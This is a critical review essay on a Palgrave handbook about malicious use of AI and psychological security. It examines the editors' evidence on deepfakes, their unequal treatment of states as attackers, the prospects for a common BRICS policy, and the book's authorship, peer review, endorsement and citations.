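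Their best figure on literacy comes from a survey of South African employees by the security company Kaspersky, in which 42% said they could tell a deepfake from a real image but only 21% could do so in a test. The gap is worrying, but the authors give no result for a country with better technical education, such as Germany or Canada, where employees might do just as badly.

Some of their cases count against the explanation. In January 2024 a finance worker at a multinational company in Hong Kong paid $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which all the colleagues he saw were deepfakes. He had been suspicious of the first message, but the call reassured him. Poverty and ignorance of technology seem to have played little part in the fraud.

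Japan would be a good test of how much social conditions matter, since it has low unemployment and a well-educated population. If it faces the same threats as Brazil or South Africa, social conditions probably matter less than the authors think. If it faces fewer, that would be some of the best evidence for their view. The chapter on Japan seems like a good place for this comparison, but its abstract doesn't mention one.

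The theory's treatment of public attitudes makes it even harder to test. The 2024 report cites a KPMG survey in which 56–75% of people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI systems, compared with 16% in Finland. This trust might protect those countries from scare stories, but in their section on Brazil, Bazarkina and Pashentsev warn that optimism can also be dangerous, because people who underestimate the risks may later overreact. If fear and confidence both make a society vulnerable, no survey of attitudes could be evidence against the theory.

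The report is also careless with at least one social statistic. It gives 1,790 homicides for Brazil in the first half of 2023, about ten a day, but the headline of the source it cites gives ten murders a day for the state of Rio de Janeiro alone. Brazil has tens of thousands of homicides a year.

### Which states count as attackers

The abstracts on China and Latin America present the United States as a source of danger, while chapter 12 includes Russia among the countries under threat. Bazarkina and Pashentsev are blunter in the 2024 report, where they write of "active hybrid warfare against Russia waged by the United States and its allies". In the section on Brazil, they describe how Google campaigned in May 2023 against a bill on online disinformation, partly through a link on its search page. They suggest that US technology companies may put pressure on opponents "even to the point of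 provoking riots". The lobbying is well documented, but they give no evidence that Google or any other company tried to start a riot.

The authors have reasonable grounds for their focus. They set out to study threats to particular countries, and such a study need not list everything those countries have done to others. Many of the platforms where people in these countries get their news are American. The authors also quote General Paul Nakasone, then director of the US National Security Agency, who confirmed in June 2022 that the United States had conducted "information operations" in support of Ukraine.

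They could have used a stronger example. In 2022 researchers at Graphika and Stanford described a network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, that spread pro-Western messages. Meta linked the network to people associated with the US military. Some work by other researchers is just as selective in the opposite direction. *Introduction to Russian AI Exploitation for Influence Operations* (2025), for example, considers how Russia's use of deepfakes and generative AI could undermine democracies.

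But a focus on victims doesn't justify using a different standard for each state. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind covert influence operations it traced to China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines. The Russian operation produced German-language material about Germany's 2025 election. OpenAI is an American company and sees only how people use its own products, so its report can't establish which state runs the most operations. It is still good evidence that Russia and China run such operations as well as being targets of them, a possibility that the sections on those two countries hardly consider.

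Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe the fake Putin broadcast of June 2023 as a new stage of psychological confrontation in the Ukrainian conflict. But in their section on Russia, they omit the March 2022 deepfake in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and they don't ask whether Russia's own operations meet the definition of malicious use. They do include two 2020 videos by the American campaign group RepresentUs, in which deepfakes of Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans that they were destroying their own democracy. Although the group stated at the end of the videos that the footage was not real, Bazarkina and Pashentsev class the Putin video as a third-level threat because it reinforced a stereotype of Russia's leader.

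The section on China has the same weakness. The authors treat Western reports of AI surveillance of the Uyghurs as part of a general effort to discredit Chinese AI. They reply that China uses predictive policing regardless of a suspect's ethnicity, and that American employers also monitor people. They don't examine the testimony, although the UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang.

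The authors' own sources also contain evidence of Chinese interest in psychological operations. *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China* (Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues, 2024) cites articles from a Chinese military website, one of them titled "Exploring the way to win the battle in the cognitive domain". In the 2024 report, Bazarkina and her co-authors use another article from that site to warn that virtual worlds could make the Chinese public easier to deceive, but they don't consider that the Chinese military might want to use the same methods on others.

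Other work by the same circle is more balanced. *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* has a chapter on deception campaigns by both the United States and Russia. In the Indian and Brazilian sections of the 2024 report, many of the suspected attackers are criminals or domestic political rivals, so a reader's judgment of these cases depends much less on their view of international politics.

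### A common BRICS policy

In 2020 Bazarkina and Pashentsev recommended that the BRICS countries set up an interdisciplinary working group on malicious use of AI and psychological security, but admitted that bilateral agreements were still the main driver of cooperation on AI. They are more hopeful in the abstract of chapter 12, where they suggest that existing projects and platforms for sharing information could form the basis of a common policy.

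The BRICS governments have since moved closer to Bazarkina and Pashentsev's language. At the July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI. Lula told the summit that AI must not become a "tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that in 2026 BRICS ministers called for deeper cooperation against disinformation, hate speech and AI-generated deepfakes. This call is close to what Bazarkina and Pashentsev wanted, but it is not a policy.

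A policy may now be harder to agree on than in 2020, when BRICS had five members. It has since admitted several more, including Iran and the United Arab Emirates, and in its summit declaration BRICS (2025) welcomed Indonesia as a member and ten other states as partners. In May 2026 the foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement because they disagreed about the Iran war, according to an Al Jazeera report quoted in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). With such divisions, the members are also unlikely to agree on who is waging psychological warfare.

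The leaders' 2025 statement also limits how far a common policy could go. It requires AI governance to operate under national regulations and respect sovereignty, so each government can keep deciding which messages count as an attack. The firmest rules have been national, such as China's labelling requirement. In Brazil, the disinformation bill that Google opposed stalled in Congress, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court made platforms liable for some illegal content even without a prior court order, including content spread by bot networks.

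Countries outside BRICS also make weak commitments on AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

Fraud is probably the best place for BRICS to start. Citizens of every member state lose money to phishing and deepfake scams, and the police can pursue the culprits without first settling which state is the aggressor. The ministers took a small step in this direction in 2026 by encouraging governments to consider joining the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

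## Who wrote the handbook, and how it was reviewed and received

The handbook has 23 authors from 11 countries, but Russian researchers wrote all four chapters on the BRICS countries, China, Japan and Latin America. The Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry highlighted the specialists from India, China, Russia and the USA in its June 2023 announcement.

Several of the foreign contributors have backgrounds that suit their subjects. Vacarelu, who wrote the chapter on political campaigns, teaches public law at the National School of Political and Administrative Studies in Bucharest. Pierre-Emmanuel Thomann, who wrote the chapter on the EU, has a doctorate in geopolitics and teaches at Jean Moulin University in Lyon. Vitali Romanovski wrote about the Middle East. According to the biographies in Pashentsev's 2021 survey of experts, Romanovski was then an analyst at the Belarusian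 Institute of Strategic Research and had worked for the UN mission in Baghdad.

The International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting says the contributors come from Asia, Europe and North America. It mentions none from South America or Africa, although chapter 20 is about Latin America and chapter 12 covers Brazil and South Africa. Local knowledge matters in such chapters. A Brazilian co-author would probably have noticed that the homicide figure in the group's 2024 report on BRICS was far too low for the whole of Brazil. The group did bring in Nelson Wong, who works at a research centre in Shanghai, for that report's section on China. But the report had only ten authors, from three countries, according to the Russian International Affairs Council.

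### How the work was divided

The figure of 11 countries counts people, and a few people did much of the writing. The table of contents of *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* gives this division:

| Authors | Chapters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pashentsev alone | 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 24, 25 | 7 |
| Pashentsev and Bazarkina, in two cases with others | 12, 13, 16, 20 | 4 |
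| Bazarkina alone | 10 | 1 |
| Other contributors | 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 23 | 13 |

Pashentsev wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 25 chapters and Bazarkina five. One or both of them worked on 12 chapters, almost half the book. Pashentsev also wrote the introduction, the conclusion and the chapter that classifies the threats, so his influence over the book's concepts was even greater than his share of the chapters.

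Darya Matyashova comes next with three chapters, including one on Germany that she wrote alone. In November 2021 she was a master's student, and two other contributors, Yury Kolotaev and Ekaterina Mikhalevich, were doctoral students at St Petersburg State University. Palgrave openly advertises "upcoming new researchers" alongside established scholars. A student can write an excellent chapter, but it is harder for a student than for a senior colleague to tell an editor and co-author that he is wrong.

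Many of the remaining authors already knew the editor's work well. Vacarelu, Thomann and Alexander Raikov belonged to Research MUAI, Pashentsev's international research group. Romanovski and Sergey Sebekin had answered his 2021 survey. Sergei Samoilenko had contributed to *Strategic Communication in EU-Russia Relations* (2020), an earlier Palgrave volume that Pashentsev edited. These authors, together with Kolotaev and Matyashova, wrote eight of the 13 chapters that Pashentsev and Bazarkina did not write.

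Editors usually recruit people they know, so there is nothing improper in this, but agreement among the chapters is weaker evidence than agreement among 23 strangers would be. Five of the 15 experts who let Pashentsev publish their survey answers in 2021 also went on to write for the handbook, so citing the survey and the book as two separate sources would partly count the same people twice.

### The editor and his research group

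Pashentsev dates the project to November 2018, when he spoke about AI and psychological security at a round table at the Russian Foreign Ministry. Research MUAI began the next year and grew to include researchers from seven countries. Pashentsev counts more than 40 articles that its members had published on the subject in indexed international journals by the end of 2021.

The International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting presents the handbook as the result of this work and calls it "the first book in this new area". That is an exaggeration, since the centre's own list of publications from 2021 includes a book on malicious use of AI and psychological security in Latin America, and another on Northeast Asia and the rest of the world. The Diplomatic Academy calls the handbook the first *comprehensive* study, which is easier to defend.

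Russian state funds have paid for some of the group's other work. The Russian Foundation for Basic Research and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences financed the two expert surveys of 2021 and 2022. The Russian Science Foundation is supporting Pashentsev's project on the strategic communication of BRICS, which runs from 2025 to 2027.

The group is still active, and much of its recent work is about BRICS. According to its *Information letter* (2025), Research MUAI held a conference on BRICS communication in Moscow that October. Pashentsev and Bazarkina then helped to organise *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Communication of the BRICS Countries* (2025), a December conference at the Diplomatic Academy, where Bazarkina was due to speak on malicious use of AI in political struggles. Vacarelu and Sebekin were also on the programme. In *BRICS Strategic Communication Is on the Rise*, an article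 for the Russian International Affairs Council, Pashentsev reports a new survey of 57 experts from 25 countries. More than 80% of the experts came from BRICS countries and none from the United States. That is understandable for a survey about BRICS, but it gives the group less contact with people likely to disagree with it.

Pashentsev's post at a foreign ministry's academy gives readers a reason to check the book for omissions, especially where he and Bazarkina discuss which states are attackers and which are victims. Someone in his position could face consequences for publishing evidence against the Russian government. The 2024 report's omission of the deepfake of Zelensky is the kind of gap a reader should look for. But his affiliation doesn't make a documented incident false. The fake poll on Brazilian television news did circulate, and his employer has no obvious stake in how he defines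 sentiment analysis.

A post can also be a sign of expertise. Raikov, who wrote *Unpredictable Threats from the Malicious Use of Artificial Strong Intelligence* (2023), is a doctor of technical sciences at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, and he headed the information and analysis department of Russia's Presidential Administration from 1993 to 1999. His scientific background is a reason to take his technical claims seriously, and his government post may be relevant if he writes about Russian policy, but neither shows whether his chapter is good.

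### Peer review before publication

St Petersburg State University's database labels the whole handbook as peer-reviewed, and Lancaster University's database gives the same label to *Automating Extremism* (2023), the chapter by Mantello, Ho and Podoletz. Neither university says how many reviewers there were or whether they read complete chapters.

The labels are not strong evidence, because universities use these databases to record the work of their own staff, and an author or librarian often chooses the category. St Petersburg State University employs both Pashentsev and Bazarkina. Palgrave doesn't mention peer review in its description of the book.

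Some academic publishers send reviewers a proposal and a few sample chapters, while others send the whole manuscript. A reviewer who saw only a proposal could judge whether a chapter on terrorists belonged in the book, but not whether Bazarkina had enough evidence for her conclusions.

In most edited books, the editor is the first person to criticise each chapter. Pashentsev, the handbook's editor, could hardly do that for the 11 chapters he wrote or co-wrote, so outside reviewers would have been especially important for them.

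Even so, the handbook probably went through more outside scrutiny than the freely available 2024 report, which Pashentsev's own centre published. That report's mistakes are a reason to check the authors' figures in the handbook, but they don't show that the handbook contains the same mistakes.

### The endorsement on the cover

Marco Ricceri, Secretary General of Eurispes, a research institute in Rome, recommends the book on its back cover. He praises its systematic organisation and its "organic, comprehensive and in-depth" treatment of the subject, and considers its projections valid. He doesn't discuss any particular chapter or finding. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so they choose favourable ones.

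Ricceri may have known some of the people involved. In 2018 the Institute of Europe, where Bazarkina works, described Eurispes as its leading counterpart in Italy. He also shares the group's interest in BRICS. According to Eurispes' *Report Tavola Rotonda sui BRICS* (2016), he played a leading part in a BRICS round table in Rome in July 2016.

He may have worked with Pashentsev's group earlier, but there is no direct evidence that he did. He isn't among the 15 experts named in the 2021 survey, though he could have been one of four other participants whose answers were not published. Pashentsev's December 2022 article on the second survey gives only the number of experts, 25 from 12 countries. The 2026 survey included at least one expert from Italy, but Pashentsev's article on it doesn't name the participants.

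### Reviews since publication

A search for independent reviews of the handbook in academic journals found none. The search may have missed one, particularly in a journal that isn't online or isn't in English. But the book came out in June 2023, long enough ago for most journals to have published a review if they were going to.

The lack of reviews could have causes other than a low opinion of the book among specialists. Long multi-author handbooks are awkward to review, and this one is expensive, with one Romanian bookseller listing the hardback at about €211. Many Western universities also cut ties with Russian state institutions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which may have made their staff less willing to review a book edited at the Diplomatic Academy.

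Pashentsev's previous Palgrave volume, *Strategic Communication in EU-Russia Relations*, did receive reviews. The reviewer for *Russia in Global Affairs* was sympathetic and thought some contributors were "undoubtedly correct" that Russia and the EU have more to unite than to divide them. The journal was hardly a neutral forum, since it also published the 2019 and 2020 articles in which Bazarkina and Pashentsev set out their main concepts.

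### Who cites the chapters

The same search found four works that cite the handbook. Pashentsev, Bazarkina and their colleagues produced three of them, all in 2024. A citation database might well list more citing works.

In the BRICS report of April 2024, Pashentsev cites chapter 2 for the three levels of threat. He also cites the chapters on China, India, and mutual trust between the United States and China as studies of individual BRICS members.

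Bazarkina, Pashentsev and Mikhalevich cite four handbook chapters, including Bazarkina's chapter on terrorists, in *Регулирование рисков, связанных со злонамеренным использованием искусственного интеллекта* (2024), an article about regulation in the United States, the EU and China. They justify the topic by pointing to many reports of criminals and terrorists using AI. They conclude that the United States has no systematic federal policy against malicious use, that the EU's AI Act pays it little attention, and that China's approach is the most centralised. To Bazarkina's credit, she and her co-authors have at least looked at the sceptical side, since they also cite Wells on terrorists' limited use of generative AI.

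In August 2024, Pashentsev and colleagues cited chapter 2 and the chapter on China in an article about threats to China's psychological security. They mistakenly gave the China chapter the page numbers of the chapter on Japan.

Researchers normally build on their own earlier work. These citations show that the authors still use the handbook's concepts, but not that anyone else finds them useful.

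The fourth work is a Serbian article on metaverses and psychological security, *Метаверзови, вештачка интелигенција и изазови за психолошку безбедност*, on the website of the Institute for Political Studies in Belgrade. It is a doubtful example of independent interest because, besides the handbook, it cites two earlier papers by Pashentsev and work by Sebekin, and a researcher from the same institute was on the programme of the December 2025 conference in Moscow. It cites the handbook as a whole, so it does not show that anyone outside the group has relied on Bazarkina's chapters in particular.
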